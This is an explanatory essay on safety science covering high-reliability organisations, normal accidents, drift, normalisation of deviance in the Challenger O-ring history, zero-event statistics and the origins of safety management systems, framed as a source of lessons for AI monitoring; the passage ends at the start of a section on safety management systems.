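# Resilience engineering, high-reliability organisations and safety management systems: how organisations look for hazards in running systems, and what this offers AI monitoring

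## Why can an organisation with a clean record be close to an accident?

Safety science is the study of how accidents arise in hazardous work and how organisations can prevent them. Three areas of it deal with finding danger in a system that is already running. Research on high-reliability organisations (HROs), which began at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s, is about organisations that run hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. A safety management system (SMS) is a formal, organisation-wide set of duties and procedures for finding hazards, controlling risk and checking that the controls work. SMSs developed through industrial regulation in the 1980s and 1990s, and international aviation rules began to require them in the 2000s. Resilience engineering, which began as a field at a symposium in Sweden in 2004, is the study and design of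 a system's capacity to cope with events nobody prepared for.

All three approaches address the same problem. Serious accidents are rare even in badly run organisations, so a manager who judges safety by counting them will usually find none, whether the operation is safe or close to disaster.

### The basic terms

Suppose a bakery runs one delivery van, and its brake pads are wearing thin. The thin pads are a hazard, a condition that could foreseeably cause or contribute to an accident. An accident is the harmful event, such as the van hitting someone. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a review of what past disasters can teach designers of AI systems, stresses that a hazard exists before it causes any harm, so engineers can still do something about it. Risk combines the predicted severity of a hazard's effect with its likelihood. The same thin pads pose a larger risk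 on a van that passes a school every morning than on one that only crosses a car park.

If the van slides over a pedestrian crossing when nobody is on it, the bakery has had a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. A precursor is an event or condition that forms part of a known path to a serious accident. A brake-fluid leak is a precursor because mechanics know that as the fluid escapes, the pedal loses pressure and the van can fail to stop. A leak can be a precursor even if there has been no near miss.

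The bakery could also track collisions per year, a lagging indicator, which measures harm that has already happened. The number of days by which the brake inspection is overdue would be a leading indicator, which measures conditions thought to change before harm does. Somebody would still have to check that overdue inspections do come before collisions.

### What 24 safe flights proved

NASA flew the Space Shuttle 24 times between April 1981 and January 1986 without losing a vehicle or a crew. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into the next flight, on 28 January 1986, and all seven astronauts died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to a joint in the right-hand solid rocket booster, where hot gas destroyed the seals and leaked through.

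The 24 good flights can be used to estimate an upper limit on the chance of a loss. Suppose each flight independently has the same chance *p* of a loss. The chance of *n* flights in a row without one is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find how large *p* could be before a clean run became less than 5% likely, we set (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms, *n* × ln(1 − *p*) is about −3, and because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three: if no events occur in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out in a medical journal in 1983, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged it on surgeons who were claiming zero deaths in their own series of operations.

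For 24 flights the rule gives 12.5%. Eypasch and colleagues state it for *n* above 30, so the exact solution, 11.7%, is more reliable here. NASA's perfect record was therefore compatible with losing a Shuttle about once every eight or nine flights.

Estimates at the time differed widely. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that working engineers estimated roughly 1 in 100 and NASA's management 1 in 100,000. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) collects other figures, including 1 in 35 from one early analysis and NASA analysts' estimate for the first flight, made after two Shuttles had been lost. The right-hand column below gives (1 − *p*)²⁴ for each estimate *p*.

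| Chance of loss per flight | Origin of the figure | Chance of 24 flights without a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | NASA management, before 1986 | 99.98% |
| 1 in 100 | Working engineers, before 1986 | 79% |
| 2 in 135 | The whole programme's record at its end in 2011 | 70% |
| 1 in 35 | An early risk analysis | 50% |
| 1 in 12 | Hindsight estimate for the first flight | 12% |

A run of flights without an accident was likely under almost every estimate of the risk, so it was weak evidence for choosing between them. It favoured management's figure over the engineers' by a factor of about 1.3, although the two figures differed by a factor of a thousand. To establish an accident rate of 1 in 100,000 from accident-free flights alone, NASA would have needed 300,000 of them, or one a day for about 820 years.

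The arithmetic assumes, not quite correctly, that every flight carried the same chance of loss and that no flight's outcome affected another's. NASA changed hardware and test procedures over time, and the 2-in-135 rate averages over a vehicle that became safer. Benjamin and colleagues report that the redesign after *Challenger* cut the estimated risk by about 40%. A worse problem is that a clean run is evidence only about the conditions in which it took place. The coldest booster joint on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C). On the morning of *Challenger*'s launch the joint was at 31°F (about −1°C), so no bound calculated from the first 24 flights applied to that launch.

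Some statisticians dislike the rule because it uses only the count. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for starting from what is already known about the hazard and then updating, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the rule's pessimism compounds when an analyst combines several such bounds. NASA could have started from the record of solid-fuel rockets. Feynman cites a range safety officer's tally of 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 was fair for mature rockets and slightly better than 1 in 100 was possible with special care. Each Shuttle carried two of these rockets. An analyst who started from those rates could not have reached an estimate of 1 in 100,000 after 24 flights.

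Flying without a loss did not make the Shuttle safer either. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, applied NASA's risk model from late in the programme to earlier dates and found no appreciable improvement over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the main causes of the risk. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the true risk just before *Challenger* was about five times what even a detailed assessment would have predicted then. Both results rely on a model that NASA built after the two losses, so they show how much risk was hidden but not that anyone would have found it. But Feynman had pointed out that unless the chance of failure is tiny, troubles and near failures will appear within a reasonable number of flights, and on the Shuttle they did. Four writers have explained in different ways how people who saw these troubles could go on believing that all was well.

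### Turner: warnings that nobody puts together

The British sociologist Barry Turner studied a decade of official inquiries into British accidents, and in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) he described a sequence that kept recurring. People start with workable beliefs about the dangers around them and take precautions that fit those beliefs. During what Turner called the incubation period, events that contradict the beliefs accumulate, but people either don't notice them or don't connect them. A triggering event ends this period, and people revise their beliefs only afterwards.

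In the bakery, the driver hears a grinding noise on wet mornings, the bookkeeper postpones a garage invoice, and a neighbour rings to complain that the van ran the crossing. Each has a harmless explanation, and no one person knows about all three. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, which claims that AI laboratories are now drifting towards failure, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) credit Turner with tracing such "failures of foresight" to an organisation's shared beliefs about its hazards. People filter what they see through those beliefs, so more data of the same kind will not necessarily help.

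Turner worked from inquiries, which follow disasters, so his method could not count the many organisations that presumably carry similar unresolved problems for years without an accident. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their three case studies, which they offer as evidence of how the process works, not of how often it ends badly. Turner's account still gives fairly specific guidance for someone watching a live system. They should collect observations that contradict the official picture of the hazards, take complaints from outsiders as seriously as reports from staff, and bring both to one place where somebody can compare them.

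### Perrow: accidents that belong to the system

The American sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that better foresight would always be enough. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he sorted technologies by two properties. A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. It has tight coupling when one step follows another so fast, and with so little slack, that people cannot stop to think. The bakery van has neither, because the driver can feel the pedal go soft and pull over. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small failures will sooner or later combine into a large one. He called such accidents "normal" because they are a property of the system, not because they are frequent.

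His leading case was Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Unit 2 stopped. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling circuit, and a relief valve opened to release it but stuck open. A lamp on the control panel was wired to the electrical command to close the valve, not to the valve's position. When the lamp went out, the operators thought the valve had shut, but coolant was still escaping. A gauge on another part of the circuit showed a high water level, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling water to avoid overfilling, and part of the core melted. Each of these faults was ordinary, and the operators' response made sense given what the panel displayed.

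Perrow's theory does not predict how often this will happen, but the record of nuclear reactors gives some evidence. The Reactor Safety Study, the first full modern risk assessment of nuclear reactors, predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. Benjamin and colleagues count three worldwide in about 15,000 reactor-years: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is four times the predicted rate, though three events is a small sample, and there would be about a 4% chance of three or more even if the prediction were right. The causes may be more informative than the rate. Only Fukushima followed a path that Benjamin and colleagues class as a known risk. They attribute the Three Mile Island melt mainly to inadequate diagnostic equipment in the control room, which the Reactor Safety Study had left out of its calculations.

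In a second reading, Barkett and colleagues argue that operators had for years handled small anomalies with informal workarounds, without reporting or analysing them, until the gap between written procedure and practice was too wide to close in an emergency. Both readings can be true, but they lead to different remedies. Managers can find and correct workarounds. If Perrow is right, some combinations of failures will cause accidents however much managers correct, and he thought society should give up certain technologies, including nuclear power. HRO researchers dispute that conclusion.

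If an organisation keeps the technology, Perrow's account suggests checking how much time operators would have if something went wrong and whether they can tell what state the system is really in. Small incidents in which one part unexpectedly affected another are also worth recording, even when they did no damage, because they reveal connections missing from the system's drawings.

### Rasmussen: drift towards a limit nobody can see

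Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, published a model in 1997 in which everyone can behave sensibly and the organisation still ends up in danger. He pictured the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three limits: the cost beyond which the business fails, the workload beyond which people can't cope, and the point beyond which performance is no longer safe. Managers push practice away from the cost limit, and staff move it away from the workload limit by looking for easier ways of working. Both pressures tend to carry practice towards the limit of safe performance. Safety campaigns push it back, but only intermittently, while the pressures are constant.

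Drift is the gradual movement of everyday practice towards the limit of safe operation. The bakery's owner stretches the interval between services to save money, and the driver, with more stops to make, starts braking later. Each change works. The owner learns of a cost overrun from the bank, and the driver learns of overwork by getting tired, but neither gets a comparable warning about the safety limit until the van crosses it. Having several layers of defence can make this worse, because the loss of one has no visible effect. People in different departments may each use up their own safety margin while counting on the others to keep theirs.

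Feynman found drift in the written rules for certifying the Shuttle's main engines. American aviation practice was to certify an engine for a given running time only after two sample engines had each run for twice as long without failure, and a crack in a turbine blade counted as a failure. NASA appears to have adopted this rule at first, but mechanics replaced parts so often that NASA had to apply it to components instead of whole engines. Blades in a fuel pump then cracked, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. A twofold margin would have meant a limit of roughly 690 seconds, but NASA set the limit at 1,375, and later tests produced cracks at 1,150. Finally, officials proposed to count only a completely fractured blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman allowed that cracks might grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them,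 but he objected that the rule had been changed without anyone knowing whether they did.

Rasmussen's model is a diagram without units, so nobody can use it to measure how far an organisation is from the limit of safe operation. It does suggest measuring changes over the past year in how people do the work, and how much pressure budgets and schedules put on them. Checking compliance with written procedure is a poor substitute, because the procedure may be much stricter than safety requires or, as with the 1,375-second rule, unsafe.

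### Vaughan: the O-rings

The American sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records of the decision to launch *Challenger*. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she described the "normalisation of deviance", in which people come to accept a departure from a safety standard because no accident has followed it. The history of one joint shows how this happened.

The contractor Morton Thiokol built each booster in segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary as backup, sealed the gap where two segments met. Putty in front of them was meant to keep hot gas away, and neither Thiokol nor NASA expected gas to touch the rings. The Presidential Commission reconstructed the history below flight by flight.

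| Date | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| 1977–79 | In tests the joint opens under pressure, where the design analysis had it closing. NASA engineers call the design unacceptable. | Thiokol keeps the design. The Commission later finds no reply to the engineers' memos. |
| November 1981, 2nd flight | Gas has eaten 0.053 inches (1.3 mm) into a primary ring. | Nobody raises it at the top-level review before the next flight. |
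| December 1982 to March 1983 | Tests persuade managers that the backup ring may not work once the joint has opened. | NASA relabels the joint a single point of failure, then waives its own rule requiring a backup. |
| February 1984, 10th flight | Gas has damaged primary rings in two joints. | Thiokol calculates a worst case of 0.090 inches, cites a test in which a ring cut to 0.095 inches still held, and NASA flies on. |
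| January 1985, 15th flight, at 53°F | Soot has passed a primary ring in a joint between segments for the first time. | Thiokol rates the condition undesirable but acceptable. |
| April 1985, 17th flight | A primary ring at the nozzle never sealed and lost 0.171 inches. Its backup eroded too. | NASA's booster manager imposes a formal launch constraint in July and waives it for each later flight. |

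NASA at first held that the rings should never erode. It then accepted erosion up to a calculated maximum, and when erosion exceeded that maximum, it counted on the backup ring, which it had already declared could not be relied on. Feynman objected in particular to officials' claim of a "safety factor of three", which they based on erosion having gone only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed. He wrote that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design did not allow for cracks.

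The numbers were also weaker evidence of safety than they looked. The gap between the predicted worst case and the successful test was about 5%, while the data behind the prediction lay up to a factor of two above and below the fitted curve. Later tests were more encouraging. A ring sealed after a cut of 0.125 inches, which the booster manager told the Commission was more than twice the worst erosion seen in a joint between segments. But the 0.171 inches of erosion at the nozzle was almost double the prediction, and it happened in a way the model did not cover, because the model assumed that the primary ring would seal.

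NASA blamed the leak test for missing the bad seal and raised the test's air pressure. Engineers already knew that higher pressure blew holes in the putty and that the holes focused hot gas on the rings. As the test pressure at the nozzle joints rose from 50 to 100 to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there increased from 12% to 56% to 88%. The test was contributing to damage in the seals it was meant to check, which is the kind of interaction Perrow had in mind.

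On the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers argued against flying in the cold. The managers compared temperatures only for flights on which rings had been damaged, and saw no pattern among them. When the Commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on 3 of 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all 4 flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four coldest flights falling among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300. The Commission chose its dividing line knowing which flights had damage, which makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had made this comparison before the launch, though anyone with the flight list could have.

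Barkett and colleagues describe Vaughan's other concept, structural secrecy, as the way division of labour and hierarchical reporting impede the flow of safety information without anybody hiding anything. NASA's upper management did not know that a launch constraint existed. Five days before the launch, staff who ran the problem-tracking system marked the O-ring entry as closed, so it did not serve as a reminder at the last review. The booster manager testified that the closure was a mistake. The Presidential Commission concluded that the people who decided to launch were unaware of the seals' recent history. Some information had reached NASA headquarters, however, in an August 1985 briefing that covered every earlier case of erosion. The Commission judged the briefing detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight, but the briefing's own recommendation was that flying was safe.

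People still disagree about how far those involved deceived themselves. Vaughan argues that they were competent and sincerely believed the launch was safe. The Commission was harsher. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, the Commission concluded that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. There is some evidence for both views. The managers who signed the waivers repeated the same reasoning in public testimony, which suggests that they believed it. But erosion had not become normal to everyone. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his vice-president in writing that a joint failure could cost lives, and in October a colleague began a report on the repair effort with the word "HELP!"

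Someone who takes Vaughan seriously would therefore keep a history of the standards as well as of the events. They would record the date and reason for each limit, waiver and new definition of failure, and compare it with what the designers first expected, not with the previous flight. They would also occasionally follow a warning up the hierarchy to see how much of it arrives. After the cold flight of January 1985, the review at Marshall had an 18-page analysis that flagged low temperature as a concern. By the top-level review the following week, it had been reduced to a one-page chart that omitted temperature.

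## How do high-reliability organisations notice trouble early?

Thiokol's engineers could argue against launching *Challenger* but could not stop the launch. On a US Navy aircraft carrier in the same years, even the most junior sailor on the flight deck could halt flight operations without asking anybody, and had a duty to do so if he saw a danger. Berkeley researchers recorded that rule while studying organisations that had so far avoided the catastrophe that Perrow's theory of normal accidents implied they would eventually have.

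### The Berkeley field studies

Political scientist Todd La Porte, organisational psychologist Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, who had trained as a physicist, studied flight operations on the Navy's nuclear-powered carriers, the federal air traffic control system, and the Californian power company Pacific Gas and Electric. At the power company, they studied the electricity grid and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. In *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, Bourrier (2011) describes the plant as a later addition.

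The carrier work is the best documented. Over three years, three senior researchers followed two ships, the *Carl Vinson* and the *Enterprise*, from training off California to the South China Sea. They went to sea for five to ten days at a time and split up on board. One might work on the deck while another watched the bridge and a third learned to launch and land aircraft from the tower. When the pace allowed, they typed up their notes every few hours. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, recalls that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little value, because researchers must already know roughly what is going on to write the questions. Much less is on record about how the team worked at the other sites. Bourrier, who later did her own fieldwork at Diablo Canyon, writes that the group never clearly set out its methods.

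*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes a naval workplace that looks badly designed for safety. Almost the whole crew changed every 40 months, and half the officers left each year. The manuals listed actions known to end badly but rarely explained how the jobs fitted together. Long-serving chief petty officers, who moved between similar ships, carried much of that knowledge. Nearly everyone was teaching one job while learning another, and the researchers thought this constant retraining kept people from growing complacent.

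Their most detailed example is the arresting gear. A landing jet catches a cable with its hook, and machines below deck called arresting-gear engines bring it to a stop. The crew must set four of these engines for each aircraft's weight and speed. An engine set for too heavy an aircraft can tear the hook out, and one set for too light an aircraft can let the jet roll off the end of the deck. Separate teams set the engines by hand in different compartments, people at two other stations repeat the settings aloud, and up to a dozen others may be following the exchange on the ship's communication circuits. The exchange sounds like chatter to a newcomer. Experienced crew members hardly listen to the words, but they react almost at once to anything that doesn't fit the routine.

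By April 1987, when the *Enterprise* made her 250,000th arrested landing, her crews had made about a million settings with no record of a wrong one costing an aircraft. By the rule of three, the true rate of such errors could have been as high as three in a million. Rochlin and colleagues estimated the rate for the whole fleet at about one in a million, because experienced deck officers and chiefs thought there had been six or seven such errors in 20 years. At that rate, a ship would have about a 37% chance of making a million settings without losing an aircraft. The *Enterprise*'s record was very good, but it can't show that she was safer than other carriers.

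The Navy also kept no record of wrong settings that somebody caught in time. The listeners protected each landing, but nobody could tell from the files how often the first check had failed, or whether it was failing more often than a year earlier. A rising number of caught errors would have been an early sign of drift.

Air traffic control was calmer. Controllers kept aircraft fixed distances apart, such as five miles, which left a wide margin for mistakes, and staff and equipment changed slowly. La Porte and Paula Consolini reported in 1991 that when traffic became heavy, colleagues gathered around the busiest controllers, watched the screen with them and pointed out possible conflicts.

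### Five principles

In 1999 Karl Weick, a psychologist who had joined the Berkeley researchers, reviewed the published case studies with Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld. They concluded that people in these organisations shared five habits of attention. They called the result "collective mindfulness", meaning that people notice fine detail and can act on it. Psych Safety's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of their paper, credits the paper with shifting the field's focus from how organisations are structured to what people in them do from moment to moment.

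Preoccupation with failure means treating any lapse as information about the whole system, and a long quiet spell as a reason for suspicion. HROs reward people who report their own mistakes, since often nobody else knows about them. Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld describe a sailor who reported losing a tool. A jet engine can suck in a loose tool, so the ship grounded all its aircraft, and his superiors commended him. The political scientist Paul Schulman found that staff at Diablo Canyon assumed the plant could fail in ways nobody had yet seen or worked out. According to PSNet's *High Reliability* (2019), a guide for hospitals, people in an HRO differ from ordinary managers in treating a near miss as a chance to find a weakness rather than as proof that the defences work.

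A count of such reports is hard to interpret, however. A ship that records few lost tools may have careful sailors, or sailors who are afraid to report losses. The 1999 paper cites Amy Edmondson's finding that better-led nursing units reported more errors because their staff were more open about them.

The second principle, reluctance to simplify, means not settling for the easy explanation that an odd event usually has. Managers put people with different training and interests on the same problem and let them disagree. This produces rival explanations and shows which parts of a plan depend on an assumption that only some people share. On the carriers, the constant rotation of officers had this effect. Newcomers questioned the usual way of doing things, old chiefs defended it, and together they went over even the standard procedures in detail. Officers also planned the next day's flying by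 arguing, and each resisted demands that would endanger his own unit.

Sensitivity to operations means paying attention to work as it happens, instead of to reports about it afterwards. The standard example is the talk on the carrier's circuits, which reveals within seconds when what is happening differs from what should be. In an interview with Coutu, an editor at *Harvard Business Review*, Weick gave a slower case from nuclear control rooms. Operators there note when an automatic system does not respond as expected or when plant data look unusual, and they switch to another procedure when the current one doesn't fit.

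These three habits are meant to catch trouble before it grows. Commitment to resilience means practising recovery, on the assumption that some trouble will get through anyway. Rochlin and colleagues watched a battle drill in which the bridge took simulated casualties and the survivors had to take over their work. To prepare for such losses, the Navy ran units below full capacity and trained officers in several jobs besides their own. A drill like this can also reveal hazards that an equipment inspection would miss, such as a task that only one person on board knows how to do.

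The fifth principle is deference to expertise, which means that whoever knows most about a problem makes the decision, whatever their rank. Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld first called it "underspecification of structures". The other four principles have little practical effect without it, because noticing a hazard is little use to someone who must wait for permission to act.

### How authority moves, and how it returns

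These organisations are hierarchical in routine work. But according to Roberts, decisions move to the people with relevant knowledge in emergencies and during very intense activity. On the flight deck, events can develop too fast for anyone to consult a superior, so a sailor who sees something wrong stops operations, and his officers review the decision later. They may criticise his judgement, but they don't punish him for a mistaken stop, and they often congratulate him in public if he was right.

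Authority returns easily because the formal ranks stay in place throughout. A senior officer told the researchers to think of the different ways of working as overlays on the official structure, and many officers changed roles several times a day. Everyone knew who would be in charge afterwards. Rochlin and colleagues thought the strict hierarchy made the informal arrangements easier, since people with secure ranks had less reason to compete over who gave the orders.

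Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that a junior sailor on an aircraft carrier can abort a landing but can't order one. A carrier usually sails where there is little other traffic, so an aborted landing is nearly always safe. At a busy airport it may not be, and pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. The pilots could not have known about the other aircraft, and the remedy was to change the runway procedures.

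Leveson and colleagues also object that staff have both caused and prevented accidents by ignoring procedures, and that usually only hindsight shows which they were doing. They recommend training front-line staff in standard emergency responses, and giving them information about the whole system if they are expected to improvise. This criticism does not undermine the carrier rule as long as stopping is safe. In other systems, someone has to design a safe way to stop before junior staff can have the power to use it.

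### Which organisations qualify?

In 1990 Roberts proposed classing an organisation as high-reliability if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not.

For some kinds of work, tens of thousands of operations without a catastrophe is a low bar. After 30,000 clean landings, by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one catastrophe in 10,000. On a day of heavy flying, a carrier's crew makes 600 to 1,000 arresting-gear settings, for 150 to 250 landings. At 200 landings a day, the ship could still lose an aircraft every 50 days of such flying, on average.

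The test also doesn't specify what counts as one occasion. The *Enterprise* had 250,000 chances to fail if one counts landings, or a million if one counts settings. If each Shuttle had carried a thousand parts whose failure could destroy it, NASA could have claimed 24,000 avoided failures before the loss of *Challenger* and passed the test. The Berkeley group never considered NASA an HRO, according to Bourrier, so it must have had a reason other than this count.

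Rochlin's 1993 definition instead describes the organisation's situation. Among other things, the public requires it both to perform well and to be safe, it cannot easily trade one for the other, and it cannot risk learning by trial and error because a single error might destroy it. He would have preferred the name "reliability-seeking", since "high-reliability" suggests a fixed standard that some organisations have met. His definition avoids the problem of counting escapes. But an organisation can meet all his criteria and have a terrible accident the next day, so we can no longer infer which practices work from which organisations qualify.

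The choice of cases is a more serious weakness. The Berkeley researchers deliberately picked organisations they already believed to be exceptionally reliable, which social scientists call selecting on the dependent variable. If someone visits ten bakeries that have never had a van crash and finds that all ten drivers drink coffee, he can't tell whether coffee has anything to do with avoiding crashes until he also visits bakeries that have had them. Roberts concedes that most research on high reliability still selects its cases this way.

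The five principles have the same problem, because Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld drew them from studies of organisations already known to be successful. Using them to explain failures has a similar flaw. Weick and Sutcliffe (2007) report that in several troubled organisations, small failures went unnoticed, people accepted simple diagnoses, managers took front-line work for granted and treated recovery as routine, and experts deferred to authority. These faults are the five principles reversed. Anyone who knows an organisation failed can probably find all five in its files, and could also find some in a successful organisation's files. The theory may fit even the founding cases only loosely. *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World*, a later study of one of them, air traffic control, reports a gap between the theory and practice.

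Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that 776 US naval aircraft were destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. These are totals for fleets of different sizes, not accident rates, but the fall is probably too large for fleet size alone to explain. It doesn't show that habits of attention made the difference, because over the same decades the Navy also introduced angled flight decks, better landing aids and radar control of approaches, which could account for much of the fall.

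Other parts of the same organisations make a better comparison. During the research, the *Enterprise* ran aground on Bishop Rock, off San Diego. Rochlin and colleagues suggest that the cause may have been partly a difficult exercise that combined two usually run separately. Roberts observed that the ship's bridge worked under more formal and traditional rules than the flight deck, and she thought a deckhand's freedom to stop operations would have helped there too. Pacific Gas and Electric, which ran Diablo Canyon, also owned the gas pipeline that exploded in San Bruno in 2010. The team had studied parts of large organisations, and whatever those parts did well had not spread to the rest.

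The nearest thing to an experiment came about by accident, when the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's training period to save money. The crew had to finish training in the middle of a demanding exercise, and Rochlin and colleagues judged that the risks to people and equipment were "visibly higher". The carrier was the same kind of ship as the others, with the same ranks and traditions, but its crew had less time to practise. This is one case and relies on the observers' impression, but it is better evidence for the value of constant training than the clean record is.

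Leveson and colleagues doubt that the lessons would transfer even if the practices did work. They argue that these organisations had nearly complete knowledge of a technology that changed slowly, and that safety rarely conflicted with their other goals, at least in peacetime. Rochlin and colleagues partly support this, reporting that the Navy still marked radar data with grease pencils and adopted a new method only after some unit had proved it at sea. But the claim about goals goes too far. The decision to shorten training traded some safety for savings, and the researchers describe crews crowding the deck with more aircraft than would be safest because a carrier is there to fight. They also call the Navy a "can-do" organisation, reluctant to admit it isn't ready until very late. PSNet's description of carriers on which everyone always puts safety first is simpler than anything the original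 team reported.

### The dispute with Perrow and Sagan

La Porte and Perrow had both contributed to the presidential inquiry into Three Mile Island, and the Berkeley group began from Perrow's analysis. The two schools' disagreement took shape only in 1993, when the American political scientist Scott Sagan published *The Limits of Safety*. He called HRO theory "optimistic" and Perrow's "pessimistic", and tested both against the history of American nuclear weapons, which the military had strong reasons to handle carefully.

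One of his cases comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence and set off the sabotage alarm. The guards later concluded that the figure was a bear. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, and it rang the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots believed that a war had begun, but an officer stopped them on the runway.

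The alarm was a safety device, but it had created a new danger through a connection nobody knew about. Sagan found enough incidents like this to side with Perrow. He also argued that the military commands often had reasons to play such events down, and so learned less from them than HRO theory would predict. Leveson and colleagues reply that his near misses support either theory. They can be read as a record of luck, or as a record of something stopping the sequence each time, given that no nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident. Both readings fit Volk Field, because the officer on the runway was a defence that worked, but we cannot tell from the history how often an officer in his place would have been too late.

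La Porte replied in 1994 in *A Strawman Speaks Up*, and he and Rochlin also published a joint rejoinder to Perrow. Bourrier reports that La Porte rejected the idea of competing theories and presented the HRO research as a continuation of Perrow's. The Berkeley team had asked how some organisations manage to run dangerous technology well, and had not claimed that they could do so forever. The charge of naive optimism therefore fails, and another accident at an HRO would not refute the research. Another year without an accident would not refute Perrow either.

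Perrow did not accept the offer of a merger. He accused the Berkeley researchers of having "gone native", meaning that they were too close to the people they studied to judge them. There are grounds for suspicion, since La Porte was a former military pilot and the 1987 article thanks the Navy as "our gracious host". But the same article reports the grounding, the overstretched crew and the reluctance to admit weakness, which a researcher who had lost their independence would have been tempted to leave out. Posting observers with different training around the ship was also a sensible precaution against bias. This evidence partly answers the charge, though a fuller account of the fieldwork would have made the answer stronger.

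Both sides' arguments about tight coupling have weaknesses. HRO researchers had cited air traffic control and aircraft carriers as tightly coupled systems that nonetheless ran safely. Leveson and colleagues answer that engineers had deliberately made air traffic control loosely coupled, by dividing the sky into sectors with controlled handovers and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake in time. Its good safety record is therefore no evidence against Perrow's theory, which never predicted accidents there. But Perrow ranked mining low on complexity and coupling and aircraft high, although mining has historically been very dangerous and airlines are very safe. He also admitted that he might have inferred how tightly coupled an industry was partly from how often it had accidents, which would make the theory circular.

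Perrow and the Berkeley group also disagreed about backups. The Berkeley group thought they were essential, while Perrow thought they added complexity and false confidence. Leveson and colleagues argue that each was right about a different kind of failure. A second person checking an arresting-gear setting helps because two people rarely make the same slip at the same time. The Shuttle's second O-ring offered much less protection because the conditions that made the first ring fail could make the second fail too. Having a second ring also helped persuade managers that it was safe to launch.

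### Reliability and safety are different properties

Leveson and colleagues object to the name "high-reliability organisation" because reliability and safety are different properties. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a component does what its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. A bakery van that starts every morning and never breaks down is reliable, but it is unsafe if the driver can't see a child in front of the bonnet. A van that never starts is unreliable, but it harms nobody.

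The loss of the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 shows that a system can fail even when each part works as designed. As the spacecraft descended, it unfolded its legs, and the movement produced a brief false signal in the landing sensors. Engineers expected this as part of normal operation. The software registered the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines while the lander was still in the air. The designers had overlooked how the legs, software and engines would affect one another.

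The flight deck's methods for finding hazards depend on people noticing a departure from the correct routine, and on the Polar Lander there was no departure to notice. Similarly, if the Navy's figure for an aircraft's weight were wrong, a dozen people could listen to the setting and all confirm the same mistake. Rochlin and colleagues saw part of this problem. They noted that an error could reach all four of the separate engine teams only if it came from the tower, which is why the tower had further independent checks. Those checks would also need a different source for the weight to catch a wrong figure.

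HRO researchers have never fully answered this objection, and Rochlin's first criterion still refers to "reliability and/or safety" as if it made little difference which. But Leveson and colleagues are a little unfair to say that HRO theory simply assumes there will be no accidents if every person and part works reliably. The staff at Diablo Canyon who worried about failures nobody had thought of were questioning the design as well as watching for departures from it, and so is anyone who won't accept the first simple explanation. Worrying isn't enough to show them where to look, though, and to find a fault like the Polar Lander's before the crash, somebody has to work through how the parts can affect one another when all of them are working properly.

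## How does a safety management system find and track hazards?

A safety management system (SMS) makes specific people responsible for analysing hazards. US law, for example, requires airlines to describe how the parts of their operation fit together, look for hazards in that description, and check that their precautions keep working. The law relies on written duties and named managers, so in principle it also works at a company whose staff lack the habits of an aircraft carrier's deck crew.

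### From detailed rules to a general duty

Governments used to manage workplace safety mainly through detailed rules. Inspectors checked that employers had the required protective equipment, and an employer who complied had met their obligations. Thomas (2012), in *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems*, calls this the "boots, belts and buckles" approach. For the bakery, such a rule might set a minimum thickness for brake pads. The rules would not cover the steep hill outside the depot unless an official had anticipated that kind of hazard.

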